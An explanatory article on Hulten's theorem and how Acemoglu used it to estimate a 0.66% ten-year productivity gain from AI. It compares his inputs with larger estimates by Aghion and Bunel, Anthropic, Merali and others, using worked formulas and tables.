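# Hulten's Theorem and Acemoglu's Estimate of AI's Effect on Productivity

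## Hulten's theorem and when it holds

According to Hulten's theorem, if one activity in an economy becomes slightly more productive, the productivity of the whole economy rises by that gain multiplied by the activity's sales as a fraction of national output. Hulten proved the theorem in *Growth Accounting with Intermediate Inputs* (1978), a paper on growth accounting, the practice of dividing a country's growth among its causes. Acemoglu used a version of it in *The simple macroeconomics of AI* (2024) to estimate how much AI could add to US productivity within ten years.

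Acemoglu, an economist at MIT, made his estimate after others had forecast much larger effects. In 2023 the investment bank Goldman Sachs forecast that generative AI, the kind that produces text and images, could raise world GDP by 7%, or almost $7 trillion, and lift productivity growth by 1.5 percentage points a year over a decade. The consultancy McKinsey put the economic potential of all AI at $17.1 trillion to $25.6 trillion, including $6.1 trillion to $7.9 trillion from generative AI. Acemoglu's paper attributes the whole sum to generative AI. Acemoglu asked whether the evidence from individual tasks supports effects of that size, and estimated that AI would raise productivity by at most 0.66% in total over ten years.

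The forecasts are for gross domestic product (GDP), while Acemoglu's 0.66% estimate is for total factor productivity (TFP). GDP is the market value of the final goods and services that an economy produces in a year, excluding goods that firms use up in making other goods. TFP is output per unit of combined labor and capital. A firm that doubles its output by doubling its staff and machines raises GDP but not TFP.

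### The theorem

In symbols, the theorem is

d ln TFP = Σ λᵢ × d ln Aᵢ

Here "d ln" stands for a small proportional change, Aᵢ is the productivity of activity i, and λᵢ is that activity's sales divided by GDP. Economists call λᵢ the Domar weight, after Evsey Domar, who proposed it in 1961. If an activity with sales equal to 5% of GDP becomes 10% more productive, aggregate TFP rises by 0.05 × 10%, or 0.5%.

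Domar weights can add up to more than one because sales include goods that firms sell to each other. In an economy with one mill and one bakery, suppose the mill sells $40 of flour to the bakery, and the bakery sells $100 of bread to households. GDP is $100, so the mill's weight is 0.4 and the bakery's is 1.0. If both become 1% more productive, the bakery gets 1% more flour from the same millers and also turns its ingredients into bread more efficiently, so the supply of bread rises by 1.4%. Hulten explained in general terms that a gain in one sector increases deliveries to other sectors, whose output then grows too.

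For a small change in a competitive economy, the formula requires only sales, which statisticians can observe. Surprisingly, the answer doesn't depend on the other details that David Baqaee lists in an essay for EconomicDynamics (2021), such as how easily buyers can find substitutes, how complex the supply chains are and how quickly labor and capital can move.

### From industries to tasks

Acemoglu applies the theorem to tasks. A task is a unit of work, such as drafting a letter, that either labor or capital (including software) can do. In his model, the economy makes a single final good out of many tasks. No task uses another task's output as an input, so each task's Domar weight is its share of GDP, and the shares add up to one.

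GDP is the price of each task times its quantity, summed over all tasks z:

Y = Σ p(z) y(z)

Now let technology improve a little. The change in real GDP is the change in each quantity, valued at the existing price:

dY = Σ p(z) dy(z)

Dividing both sides by Y, and multiplying and dividing each term on the right by y(z), gives

dY/Y = Σ [p(z) y(z)/Y] × [dy(z)/y(z)]

The first bracket is the task's share of GDP, which Acemoglu writes χ(z). The second is the proportional change in the task's output. Some of that change comes from the new technology, and some from labor and capital moving into or out of the task. Across the whole economy these movements cancel out, for a reason explained below, and only the productivity gain π(z) remains. Since total labor and capital have not changed, all of the extra output counts as TFP:

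d ln TFP = Σ χ(z) π(z)

A productivity gain in a task is a cost saving, because a task that needs 10% fewer inputs costs 10% less. If the savings average π̄ across the tasks that AI affects, the sum reduces to π̄ times those tasks' share of GDP. Experiments usually measure savings in labor alone, so Acemoglu multiplies those savings by the labor share, the fraction of costs that goes to workers. If labor makes up 60% of an industry's costs, doing the same work with 20% less labor cuts total costs by 12%.

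### Why reallocation drops out

When tasks become cheaper, prices change and workers move in response. The formula leaves out these effects on the grounds that workers in a competitive economy already work where they are worth most.

Suppose one more hour of labor adds $30 of output whether it is spent drafting letters or answering calls. The amounts are equal because firms would otherwise gain by shifting workers between the tasks. Moving an hour from one task to the other therefore loses $30 of output and adds $30. If software then makes letter-drafting 1% more productive, the value of an hour differs between the tasks by at most 30 cents. If about 1% of hours move in response, the move adds at most 1% of 1%, or 0.01%, to output, compared with a direct gain of 1%. This is an example of the envelope theorem, which implies that small changes in how labor is allocated barely affect output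 when the allocation is already close to the best one.

The argument needs four conditions:

- Markets are competitive and efficient, so that prices reflect what each input adds to output.
- Production has constant returns to scale, meaning that doubling all inputs doubles output. This condition is weaker than it looks. According to Baqaee's essay in EconomicDynamics, the theorem survives even fixed costs and the entry and exit of firms, provided that the outcome is efficient.
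- The change is small. With a large one, many hours move and the differences in value between them are large too.
- Total labor and capital stay fixed.

The last condition separates the effect on TFP from the effect on GDP. If firms respond to AI by investing more, GDP grows further, and Acemoglu adds a term for this: d ln Y = d ln TFP + s_K × d ln K, where K is the capital stock and s_K is capital's share of income. The term can be large. In earlier work, when Hulten counted the capital accumulation that productivity growth itself caused, productivity's share of US economic growth from 1948 to 1966 rose from 34% to nearly 64%.

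Real markets routinely violate the efficiency condition, and then the theorem fails even for small changes. Baqaee and Farhi (2020), in *Productivity and Misallocation in General Equilibrium*, extended it to economies with taxes, markups (prices above cost) and obstacles to moving resources. In such an economy, a firm's spending on an input no longer measures what the input adds to output, so sales are the wrong weights. The effects of moving workers between firms also no longer cancel out. A firm with a high markup produces too little, so an hour of labor is worth more there than elsewhere, and any change that draws workers toward it raises TFP by itself.

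According to the essay in EconomicDynamics, Baqaee and Farhi used firm-level markups to attribute about half of US TFP growth between 1997 and 2014 to better allocation of resources across firms. By the same account, removing all markups in 2015 would have raised TFP by about 20%. Acemoglu assumes competitive markets and writes that a noncompetitive version of his model would not materially change his results. The US figures are a reason to doubt that reallocation is always negligible, but they don't show whether ignoring it makes an estimate of AI's effect too high or too low. That depends on whether AI moves workers toward or away from firms with high markups.

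### Four ways for AI to raise productivity

Acemoglu distinguishes four channels through which AI can act on this economy.

In automation, AI takes over tasks that people used to do, such as summarizing text, classifying data and some clerical work. With task complementarity, people keep the task and do it better. A programmer who gets ready-made subroutines from an AI model can spend more time on the rest of the program and become better at it. In deepening of automation, AI improves work that machines already did, such as automated IT security or inventory control. AI can also create new tasks and products.

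Acemoglu's headline figure covers only automation and task complementarity. Both lower the cost of performing a task, so the distinction between them doesn't affect the productivity formula, though it matters a good deal for wages. He leaves out deepening because generative AI affects different tasks from those that robots and earlier software took over. He cites a negative association between measures of exposure to AI and to robots.

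Hulten's theorem is harder to apply to new tasks, because a Domar weight is calculated from existing sales and a task that nobody performs yet has none. Acemoglu leaves new tasks out of his headline figure and discusses them separately. He warns that some, such as deepfakes or manipulative advertising, may do more harm than good, but he also thinks larger productivity gains will probably depend on new tasks for workers.

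### What happens when the change is large

When a task becomes much cheaper, its share of spending changes, so its Domar weight from before the change is no longer accurate. Baqaee and Farhi calculated how much this matters in *The Macroeconomic Impact of Microeconomic Shocks* (2017, published in Econometrica in 2019). The exact effect of a large change is the sum of the effects of many small changes, each calculated with the Domar weight at that step. Averaging the weights from before and after the large change gives a good approximation.

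The elasticity of substitution, σ, determines whether the weight rises or falls. It measures how readily people switch toward a task that becomes cheaper. If σ is 1, the task's share of spending stays constant, and Hulten's formula is right for changes of any size when both sides are in logarithms. If σ is above 1, tasks are substitutes and the cheaper task's share grows. If σ is below 1, tasks are complements and the cheaper task's share falls, because people buy more of it but not enough to make up for its lower price. Acemoglu sets σ at about 0.5, following an estimate by the economist Anders Humlum, although Acemoglu's productivity formula does not use σ.

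Baqaee and Farhi illustrate the problem by comparing electricity with Walmart. A large loss of electricity would do far more damage than an equal shock to Walmart, because shoppers can go to another store, while almost nothing runs without power. Hulten's formula implies that the damage would be equal, because electricity and Walmart each have sales of roughly 4% of US GDP.

Baqaee and Farhi's historical case is the oil crisis of the 1970s. Spending on crude oil rose from 1.8% of world GDP in 1972 to 7.6% in 1979, and they estimate that oil production fell 13% below trend. Weighting that shortfall by the 1972 share gives a loss of world output of 1.8% × 13%, or 0.23%. Weighting it by the average of the 1972 and 1979 shares, 4.7%, gives 0.61%, about 2.6 times as much. They concede that the 13% is open to dispute, but the ratio between the two results does not depend on it.

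With complements, Hulten's formula understates the losses when an input becomes scarcer, as oil did, and overstates the gains when tasks become cheaper, as they do with AI. Baqaee and Farhi's calculation for long-run US growth is therefore the closer parallel to AI. Between 1948 and 2014, industries with fast productivity growth lost share and slow-growing bottleneck industries gained it, a pattern called Baumol's cost disease. If every industry had kept its 1948 share, aggregate TFP would have grown by about 87%. It actually grew by 68%, a reduction that they round to 20 percentage points. Some of this reduction arises because people change what they buy as they get richer, and the calculation does not separate that effect from complementarity.

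### A worked example

For a simple economy, we can compare Hulten's approximation with an exact formula. Suppose that tasks with a share *s* of all spending become cheaper by *a* log points, while total labor and capital stay fixed. A cost cut in log points is the natural logarithm of the old cost divided by the new cost. A 10% cut is 0.105 log points, which is close to 0.10, but a 90% cut is 2.30.

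Set all task prices to 1 before the change. Afterwards the cheaper tasks cost e^(−a), and if σ is constant, the cost of a unit of final output is

P = [1 − s + s·e^(−(1−σ)a)]^(1/(1−σ))

The same labor and capital can now produce 1/P times as much, so the gain in log points is

−(1/(1−σ)) × ln(1 − s + s·e^(−(1−σ)a))

Baqaee and Farhi derive an equivalent expression for an economy in which labor moves freely between uses.

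If the tasks take 30% of spending, their cost falls by 90%, and σ is 0.5, then the exponential term is 0.316 and the expression inside the logarithm is 0.795. Its logarithm is −0.23, and multiplying by −2 gives a gain of 0.46 log points, which is a 58% rise in output. The share of spending on these tasks drops from 30% to 12%.

There are two ways to put the same case through Hulten's formula. Multiplying the share by the fractional saving gives 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.27, which is too low. Multiplying it by the log saving gives 0.3 × 2.30 = 0.69, which is too high. Critics of estimates like Acemoglu's often object that the theorem holds only for small changes. That is true, but it does not settle whether an estimate is too low or too high, which depends on how the savings are measured and on σ:

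| σ | Exact gain (log points) | Rise in output | Cheaper tasks' share of spending afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.31 | 37% | 4% |
| 0.5 | 0.46 | 58% | 12% |
| 1 | 0.69 | 100% | 30% |
| 2 | 1.31 | 270% | 81% |

The fractional version, 0.27, is too low in every row. The log version is too high for complements, exact at σ = 1, and too low for substitutes.

All of these gains depend on workers being able to move from the cheaper tasks to others. If they have to stay, the 58% gain at σ = 0.5 shrinks to 37%, because the cheaper tasks then produce ten times as much output when only a little more is useful. At σ = 0.2 the gain would be 9%, well below even the fractional version. Reallocation can therefore account for much of the gain from a large change, though it matters little for small ones.

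With complements there is also a ceiling. As the cheaper tasks approach a cost of zero, output approaches

(1−s)^(−1/(1−σ))

times its old level. With s = 0.3 and σ = 0.5 this is 0.7^(−2), or 2.04. Making 30% of the economy's tasks free would about double output and do no more, since the other 70% still take as much labor and capital as before. Growth economists call tasks that hold back the total in this way weak links. When σ is 1 or more, there is no ceiling.

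The choice of formula hardly matters when savings are as small as Acemoglu's. If tasks with 5% of spending become 15% cheaper, the fractional version gives a gain of 0.75%, the log version 0.81% and the exact formula, at σ = 0.5, 0.78%. Approximation error this small cannot explain why his estimate is so far below the forecasts of 2023, but the inputs can explain it.

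## How Acemoglu arrives at 0.66 percent

To use the formula, Acemoglu needs the share of GDP that comes from tasks AI will affect within ten years, and the average cost saving in those tasks. He gets each by multiplying two fractions:

- Share of GDP affected: 20% of labor tasks exposed to AI × 23% of those profitable to hand over = 4.6%
- Average cost saving: 27% saving in labor costs × 53.5% labor share = 14.4%

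Multiplying the two results gives 0.66%.

The same calculation works in dollars. With US GDP at about $28 trillion, tasks exposed to AI account for $5.6 trillion a year, and the tasks where AI would pay for itself account for $1.3 trillion of that. About $690 billion of the $1.3 trillion goes to workers. Saving 27% of this labor cost frees $186 billion a year, or 0.66% of GDP.

The 0.66% is the total gain after ten years. Spread evenly, it adds about 0.066 percentage points to growth each year (the paper gives 0.064). Economists usually quote productivity growth per year, so the figure is easy to mistake for an annual rate. A rate of 0.66% a year would compound to 6.8% over a decade, about ten times the actual estimate.

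### Exposed tasks

The 20% starts from *GPTs are GPTs* (Eloundou, Manning and colleagues, 2023), which studied how language models, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT, could affect jobs. The study used O*NET, a US government database that breaks 1,016 occupations down into 19,265 tasks. Human raters and the AI model GPT-4 judged from written descriptions whether AI would let a worker finish each task significantly faster at the same quality. By these ratings, a language model alone would speed up about 15% of tasks, and software built on such models would raise the share to between 47% and 56%.

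Exposure is a judgment about what is technically possible, made without timing workers on these tasks. Eloundou and colleagues do not predict when firms will adopt the technology.

Acemoglu uses a finer index from the same research. For each task, GPT-4 estimated how much of the work AI could do: none, a quarter, half, three quarters or all of it. The ratings allow for software that did not exist yet. Acemoglu counts a task as exposed only if it is rated above half, which leaves 4,089 tasks, about 21% of the total. He chose this cutoff, which excludes tasks rated at half and counts those rated at three quarters in full.

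He then combines the tasks into occupations and weights each occupation by its share of US wages from 2019 to 2022. Exposed work accounts for 20% of wages. He treats that as 20% of GDP, assuming that exposed work's share of output equals its share of wages.

### Profitable tasks

Even when AI can do a task, it may cost more than the worker. Svanberg, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond AI Exposure*, estimated how often this is true in computer vision, the use of AI to interpret images. They identified 420 vision tasks, such as inspecting products for damage, and asked people who knew the jobs how accurate an AI system would have to be to replace the worker. They used the required accuracy to estimate the cost of building, training and running a suitable system, then compared this with the cost of human labor.

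Svanberg and colleagues imagine a bakery where five bakers each earn $48,000 a year. Checking whether ingredients have gone bad takes up about 6% of their work, so a camera system that did this would save about $14,000 a year. Developing and maintaining the system would cost far more. A large firm could spread the same fixed cost over many more workers, but most firms are too small. The researchers conclude that automation would be cost-effective for only 23% of the wages paid for vision tasks.

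Acemoglu applies this 23% to every exposed task, whether or not it involves images. He acknowledges that this step is not innocuous, but says he has no comparable estimate for other kinds of AI. According to Svanberg and colleagues, the exposure ratings from *GPTs are GPTs* cover only language tasks, so the 20% and the 23% describe largely different work. Their model also considers only systems that replace a person in a task, while Acemoglu's exposed tasks include many where AI would assist. He also treats the 23% as the share that will be profitable within ten years, although Svanberg and colleagues calculated it "at today's costs".

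The 23% is therefore a modeled estimate for vision, and for everything else it is an assumption.

### Cost savings

The 27% is the average result of two experiments. Shakked Noy and Whitney Zhang (2023) gave white-collar workers writing assignments, such as press releases, designed to take 20 to 30 minutes. Workers with access to ChatGPT-3.5 finished 40% faster, and their work scored 18% higher for quality. Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond (2023) studied a company that gave some of its customer service staff a custom AI assistant. These staff resolved customers' problems about 14% faster, with a slight fall in quality that was not statistically significant. Less skilled staff gained the most, and the most skilled fifth did not get faster.

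Acemoglu ignores the changes in quality, averages 40% and 14%, and treats the result, 27%, as a saving in labor costs. Both numbers were measured, but in only two activities. He assumes that 27% is also the average saving across all the exposed tasks where AI is profitable.

Averaging the 40% and 14% figures also requires them to be in the same units. "40% faster" can mean 40% less time per task, which is 67% more output per hour, or 40% more output per hour, which is only 29% less time per task. The formula requires the time saved, since that is what lowers the cost of a task. If the 40% is time saved but the 14% is extra output per hour, the second time saving is 12%, the average falls to 26%, and the TFP gain falls to 0.64%. If both figures are extra output per hour, the average time saving is 20% and the TFP gain is 0.50%.

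The labor share of 53.5% is the best supported of the four inputs. Acemoglu calculates it from official income data for 14 industries, giving more weight to industries with more exposed work. Without that weighting, the labor share is 57.6%.

The often-quoted figure of 0.7% comes from the April 2024 draft of the paper, where Acemoglu put the maximum gain at 0.71% in the abstract. The later working paper and the journal version, which appeared in *Economic Policy* in 2025, both have 0.66%. A different labor share could account for the change. With the other three inputs as they are now, a labor share of 57%, which is close to the unweighted figure, gives 0.71%. But an exposed share of 21.4% instead of 20% would also give 0.71%, so the totals alone don't show which input he revised.

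### Changing the inputs

Acemoglu tests how much the result depends on the inputs by changing one at a time.

Acemoglu first adds a third experiment, in which Sida Peng and colleagues (2023) asked freelance programmers to write a web server in JavaScript. Those with GitHub Copilot, an AI coding assistant, finished 55.8% faster. He leaves the experiment out of his main estimate because the task was unusually well defined and Copilot's training covered it extensively. Including it raises the average labor saving to 36% and the TFP gain to 0.89%.

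Next he lets AI become cheaper, using a scenario from Svanberg and colleagues in which the cost of computer vision falls by 10% a year. Automation then becomes profitable for as much as 30% of the exposed work instead of 23%. This raises the share of GDP affected to 6% and the TFP gain to about 0.9%. Acemoglu does not report the result of making both changes at once, which would be a gain of about 1.2%.

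These results are above 0.66%, yet he describes 0.66% as a likely upper bound. It is not a bound in the mathematical sense. It reflects his judgment that the main estimate omits several things that would lower it:

- Few firms were using AI. He cites a survey in which less than 1.5% of US businesses had invested in it, though the survey dates from 2019, before ChatGPT.
- Firms have to reorganize before a new technology pays off. He cites a prediction that for digital technologies this phase lasts at least 20 years.
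- Some exposed tasks are harder for AI to learn than the tasks in the experiments.

He puts a number only on the last of these.

### Tasks that are hard to learn

Acemoglu calls a task easy to learn if it has a reliable measure of success and a simple link between actions and results. Examples include boiling an egg and writing a standard piece of code, which either works or crashes. These tasks can be hard for people, and AI saves the most when they are expensive for people to do.

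In a hard-to-learn task, the right action depends heavily on context and there is usually no clear measure of success. Acemoglu's example is finding the cause of a persistent cough. Many conditions and past events could be responsible, and he knows of no large, reliable dataset of successful diagnoses. Without one, an AI system has to learn from what doctors usually do. The best doctors are also hard to identify, so he expects the system to perform about as well as an average doctor, which limits the savings.

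To find out how many exposed tasks are hard, Acemoglu and a research assistant built a classifier. They first sorted the verbs in the task descriptions by hand, putting "count", "draft" and "transcribe" in the easy group, for example, and "advise", "diagnose" and "hire" in the hard one. They sorted 332 broader work activities the same way and used software to group the tasks into 100 topics by their wording. They then labeled a random sample of 500 exposed tasks as easy or hard and trained a model to reproduce those labels from the verbs, activities and topics.

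The model put 72.6% of exposed work, weighted by wages, in the easy group. It gave a 98% probability that maintaining equipment service records is easy, and about 10% for interviewing credit card applicants. Some results are less convincing, such as the 67% probability that writing reports or academic papers on climate research is easy. The model gave that probability because "write" counts as an easy verb, and Acemoglu himself thinks it understates the difficulty. The 72.6% figure looks more precise than it is, because the model extrapolates from a few hundred human judgments to thousands of tasks.

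For easy tasks he keeps the labor saving of 27%. For hard tasks he assumes 7%, half of what Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond found in customer service, on the grounds that most hard tasks should be more difficult for AI than simple customer service. No experiment measured the 7%. Multiplied by the labor share, it becomes an overall saving of 3.7%, and the estimate is

4.6% × (72.6% × 14.4% + 27.4% × 3.7%) = 0.53%

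The assumed 7% saving on hard tasks has a limited effect on the estimate. If AI saved nothing on hard tasks, the total would be 0.48%, and if it saved as much as on easy ones, the total would return to 0.66%. Given his split between easy and hard tasks, the distinction can lower the estimate by about a quarter at most.

### From TFP to GDP

To get from TFP to GDP, Acemoglu has to add the effect of extra investment. He first assumes that the capital stock grows at the same rate as GDP. Capital's share of income in the private business sector is 43%, so

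d ln Y = d ln TFP + 0.43 × d ln Y

Solving for d ln Y means dividing the TFP gain by 0.57, or multiplying it by about 1.75.

For a higher estimate, he uses a model that he and the economist Pascual Restrepo developed to study earlier automation. It allows for shifts between tasks and between industries and implies that firms would invest more. He makes two assumptions that push the estimate up, namely that all of this investment happens within the ten years and that it does not drive up the return investors require.

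| Total gain over ten years | TFP | GDP if capital grows in line with it | GDP with more investment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same saving on all tasks | 0.66% | 1.16% | 1.56% |
| Smaller saving on hard tasks | 0.53% | 0.93% | 1.40% |

These GDP figures, rather than the 0.66%, are comparable to Goldman Sachs's forecast of a 7% rise in world GDP, and even the highest is less than a quarter of that. According to MIT's *What do we know about the economics of AI?*, an article about Acemoglu's research, US GDP has grown by about 3% a year since 1947. At that rate, the economy grows in four to six months by roughly as much as AI would add in a decade.

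The MIT article gives his estimates as a GDP gain of 1.1% to 1.6% over ten years and a productivity gain of roughly 0.05% a year. The GDP range matches the first row of the table, but the productivity figure matches the second.

The further GDP increase in the last column does not add to welfare, because households in Acemoglu's model fund the extra investment by consuming less than they otherwise could. Consumption rises by the TFP gain divided by 0.57, the same percentage as in the middle column.

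### Harmful new tasks

GDP can also mislead when AI creates products that people pay for but would be better off without. Acemoglu illustrates this with an experiment on social media by Leonardo Bursztyn and colleagues (2023). College students needed an average payment of $53 to give up TikTok or Instagram for a month, but would have paid an average of $19 to get everyone in their network, including themselves, off the platforms, which suggests that many used them only because others did.

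Acemoglu assumes that companies could collect the full $53, so that each dollar of revenue comes with a net loss to users of 19/53, or about 36 cents. He then estimates how much revenue might come from activities like this:

- The revenue of Meta, Alphabet, Snapchat, TikTok and X comes to $460 billion, or 1.64% of US GDP.
- Spending on IT security comes to at least $78 billion, or 0.28% of GDP.
- He assumes that attackers spend at least a third as much as defenders, which adds about 0.09%.

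The total is about 2% of GDP. If AI created new activities on this scale, GDP would appear to rise by 2%, while welfare would fall by 2% × 0.36, or 0.72%. (One passage of the paper misprints this as 0.072%.)

Acemoglu calls this attempt very speculative, and the numbers are weaker than those behind the 0.66%. The 2% is mostly the existing revenue of a few companies, not a forecast of what AI will add, and Meta and Alphabet earn much of their revenue outside the US. It also includes Google's search advertising, which Acemoglu concedes may be mostly harmless. The loss of 36 cents per dollar comes from college students' views of two apps, but he also applies it to search advertising and cyberattacks.

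The example shows that revenue and welfare can move in opposite directions, but it gives little indication of the likely size of the effect, and Acemoglu does not subtract the 0.72% from his main estimate. He also does not estimate the effect of useful new tasks, such as those that could arise if AI gave electricians or nurses better information while they worked. He doubts that many such tasks will appear soon, because the industry is concentrating on automation and on making money from personal data.

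## Why the same formula gives other economists larger numbers

Aghion and Bunel (2024), in *AI and Growth*, put their own inputs into Acemoglu's formula and got a TFP gain of 6.8% over ten years, or 0.68 percentage points a year. They expect AI to add about as much each year as Acemoglu expects in a decade. The MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity*, a web page updated in November 2026, compares the inputs. The last column below adds how much of the gap comes from each one:

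| Input | Acemoglu | Aghion and Bunel | Ratio | Part of the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exposed tasks' share of GDP | 20% | 60% | 3.0 | 47% |
| Profitable share | 23% | 50% | 2.2 | 33% |
| Saving in labor costs | 27% | 40% | 1.5 | 17% |
| Labor share | 53.5% | 57% | 1.07 | 3% |
| TFP gain over ten years | 0.66% | 6.8% | about 10 | 100% |

Because the ratios multiply, the last column splits the gap in proportion to their logarithms. Exposure and profitability account for four fifths of the gap. The labor share is hardly in dispute, since Aghion and Bunel took their 57% from an earlier version of Acemoglu's paper. So a lower labor share probably also brought his estimate down from 0.71% to 0.66%.

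Aghion and Bunel also give a range for the gain, from 0.07 points a year with the lowest value they consider for every input to 1.24 points with the highest. They call 0.68 their median estimate, though it is the product of four chosen values.

They also make an estimate without the formula, by assuming that AI will raise productivity as much as earlier technologies did. Annual growth in labor productivity, or output per hour of work, rose by 1.3 percentage points in Europe during the electricity boom of the 1920s and by 0.8 points in the United States during the computer boom around 2000. These figures are a useful guide only if AI proves as important as electricity or computers, which is much of what the economists disagree about.

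### Exposure

Acemoglu's 20% comes from ratings of individual tasks. Aghion and Bunel cite a task-based study by Gmyrek and colleagues (2023) that also found a figure near this, 18.5%, for advanced countries. They take their own 60% from Pizzinelli and colleagues (2023), whose method looks at the abilities that work requires and gives about 60% for the United States and 68% for the United Kingdom.

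Ability-based figures fit the formula less well because a job that depends on reading and reasoning can count as exposed even if AI could take over only a few of its tasks. Svanberg and colleagues did not use ability-based data in their study because it does not translate into a model of tasks. Aghion and Bunel also had to assume that exposed tasks make up the same share of GDP as they do of all tasks.

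Acemoglu's estimate that 20% of tasks are exposed to AI may still be too low. The share depends on his cutoff, and under the task ratings he used, about half of all tasks are exposed once software built on language models is included. An exposed share of 50% would raise his productivity estimate to 1.7% without any argument based on abilities.

### Profitability

Aghion and Bunel rightly object that the 23% holds only at current costs, so applying it to the next decade assumes AI will get no cheaper. They conclude from projections by Svanberg and colleagues that the profitable share would reach about 50% in ten years if costs fell by 22% a year, and about 80% if they fell by 50% a year.

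They chose 50% because computing has been getting about 22% cheaper each year. But computing is only part of the cost of a vision system, and Svanberg and colleagues found that the price of data, the cost of engineering and the accuracy required all matter more. Even with free data, free computing and minimal engineering, firms that built their own systems could profitably automate only 49% of vision work, measured by wages. For 50% to be profitable, nearly all the costs would therefore have to fall steeply.

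Sharing systems between firms could matter more than cheaper computing. The 23% figure is for the case where every firm pays for its own system. If one system could do a given task for the entire US economy, the share would be 88% even if costs did not fall. *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration* (Li, Aboutorabi and colleagues, 2026) updates this work with a model in which AI can also do part of a task. It finds that automation is cost-effective for 10.8% of vision wages when each firm builds its own system, 96.7% when the firms in an industry group share one, and 99.6% when the whole economy does.

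In Acemoglu's formula, 10.8% would give a TFP gain of 0.31%, and 96.7% would give 2.8%. These results are rough because the new shares already leave out the part of each task that people still do.

Language models resemble the shared case, since many customers use the same few models. But Brookings' *The last mile problem in AI*, an article about the 23% result, attributes the low figure to the cost of adapting AI to each business, and general-purpose models may need adapting too. Svanberg and colleagues give other reasons why sharing could be slow. A system that finds broken bones in X-rays may not find cancer in ultrasound images, vendors have to persuade firms one by one, and firms may refuse to share the data that training requires. Neither Svanberg and colleagues nor Li and colleagues calculated the profitable share for language models, so Aghion and Bunel's 50% is as much an assumption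 as Acemoglu's 23%.

### Savings

Aghion and Bunel base their 40% saving on the same experiments Acemoglu discusses. They include the one with programmers and use 25% instead of 14% for customer service, because the benefit grew during the first months. Two later estimates of the savings are much higher.

The AI company Anthropic based its estimate on conversations with its model Claude. According to *The AI Productivity Gap* (Adhikari, 2026), Claude estimates how long a professional would need for a task without AI and how long the user took with it. By these estimates, tasks went 9 to 12 times faster on average, compared with 1.2 to 1.6 times in the experiments behind Acemoglu's 27%. Anthropic first calculated a labor productivity gain of 1.8 percentage points a year, then lowered it to between 0.7 and 1.2 points to allow for tasks where Claude fails and for bottlenecks elsewhere in a job.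 Acemoglu's figure measures TFP, so the two are not directly comparable.

Adhikari points out that people bring Claude the tasks they expect it to do well, and that Claude is judging its own usefulness. The 1.8-point estimate excludes tasks with fewer than 200 observations, and including them would raise it to about 5 points. But some of the difference from the early experiments may be real, because models have improved since then.

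Anthropic's estimate is larger than Acemoglu's partly because it leaves out the profitable share, on the grounds that people who use Claude must find it worthwhile. That omission alone would make Acemoglu's estimate 4.3 times as large, though Adhikari attributes the whole gap to the speedups. Anthropic's argument is reasonable for people who already use Claude, but it does not show that everyone else with similar tasks would benefit.

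The other high estimate comes from an experiment. Merali (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity*, gave more than 500 consultants, data analysts and managers short professional tasks, with or without one of 13 language models. Those with AI earned 81% more per minute at a fixed rate per task. Each year of progress in the models cut the time per task by a further 8%. Merali extended that trend five years ahead, to the middle of the decade, which gives a productivity gain of 175%, and calculated

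0.199 × 1.751 × 0.57 = 19.9%

This calculation has two problems. It omits the profitable share, because Merali assumes that AI will be cheap enough to use on every exposed task. It also uses a productivity gain where the formula requires a cost saving. A worker who becomes 175% more productive saves only 64% of the time each task took.

Using 64% instead of 175% gives a result of 7.2%. The exact formula for large changes, with an elasticity of substitution (σ) of 0.5, gives 9.6%, or 2.1% if only 23% of exposed tasks are profitable. The experiment still suggests that Acemoglu's time saving of 27% is too low. An 81% productivity gain is a time saving of 45%, which would raise his estimate from 0.66% to 1.1%.

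### Industry models and scenarios

The OECD working paper *Miracle or Myth?* (2024) combines similar inputs with a model of how industries supply each other. It estimates that AI will add 0.25 to 0.6 percentage points a year to TFP growth over ten years. *Aggregate Productivity Gains from Artificial Intelligence* (Filippucci, Gal and Schief, 2026) makes projections for 65 US industries and raises the upper figure to 0.9 points.

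In Filippucci and colleagues' model, AI helps knowledge-intensive services most and manual work least. Spending could then shift toward industries with slower productivity growth and hold back total growth, as in Baumol's cost disease. They find that this effect is small if buyers readily switch between industries' products or if workers and capital can move freely.

Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, take a different approach. Instead of choosing one set of inputs, they work out the consequences of three. They compare the economy at the start of 2030 with one without AI:

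| | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of labor tasks that AI affects | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Share of that work actually done with AI | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Cost cut where AI is used, in log points | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.80 |
| The same cut as a percentage | 26% | 36% | 55% |
| TFP gain | 0.7% | 3.1% | 13.4% |
| GDP gain | 1.6% | 8.3% | 32.4% |

The modest scenario uses nearly the same inputs as Acemoglu and gives nearly the same TFP gain, but reaches it by 2030 instead of over a full decade. In the extreme scenario, AI does 30% of all labor tasks, compared with 4.6% in Acemoglu's estimate.

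For the substantial scenario, Hulten's formula gives

0.6 × 0.30 × 0.40 × 0.45 = 0.032

where 0.6 is the labor share. The exact result is 0.029, because Korinek and colleagues also set σ at 0.5 and the log version of the formula is too high when tasks are complements. In the extreme scenario the approximation gives 0.144 and the exact formula 0.122. (The TFP gains in the table also include a small contribution from AI in research.) These errors are minor next to the differences in inputs, which make the gain in the extreme scenario about 20 times as large as in the modest one.

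Korinek and colleagues attach no probabilities to the scenarios. They wrote the paper for Anthropic's research institute, and the company has a commercial interest in the subject. But they start from savings of 0.30 to 0.45 log points, about a quarter of what an earlier Anthropic study estimated from conversations with Claude. *What will our economic future look like?*, Anthropic's page accompanying the paper, lists Acemoglu among the economists who commented on a draft. Some reviewers considered the extreme scenario a thought experiment, while others thought the modest one understated effects already visible in the data.

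### Which input matters most

Suppose that AI did all the work in the tasks Acemoglu expects it to affect, at no cost. Labor in these tasks accounts for 4.6% × 53.5%, or about 2.5%, of all spending. The formula for the ceiling on output, with σ at 0.5, gives

(1 − 0.025)^(−2) = 1.05

Free labor in these tasks would therefore raise output by only about 5%, which is less than Aghion and Bunel expect from a saving of 40%. To get a much larger effect, AI has to reach more of the economy. The next table shows the exact gain at σ = 0.5 for three shares of spending and three savings in labor costs:

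| Labor in affected tasks, as a share of all spending | 27% saving | 64% saving | Free labor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5% (Acemoglu) | 0.7% | 2.0% | 5.1% |
| 10.7% (all of Acemoglu's exposed tasks) | 3.2% | 9.1% | 25% |
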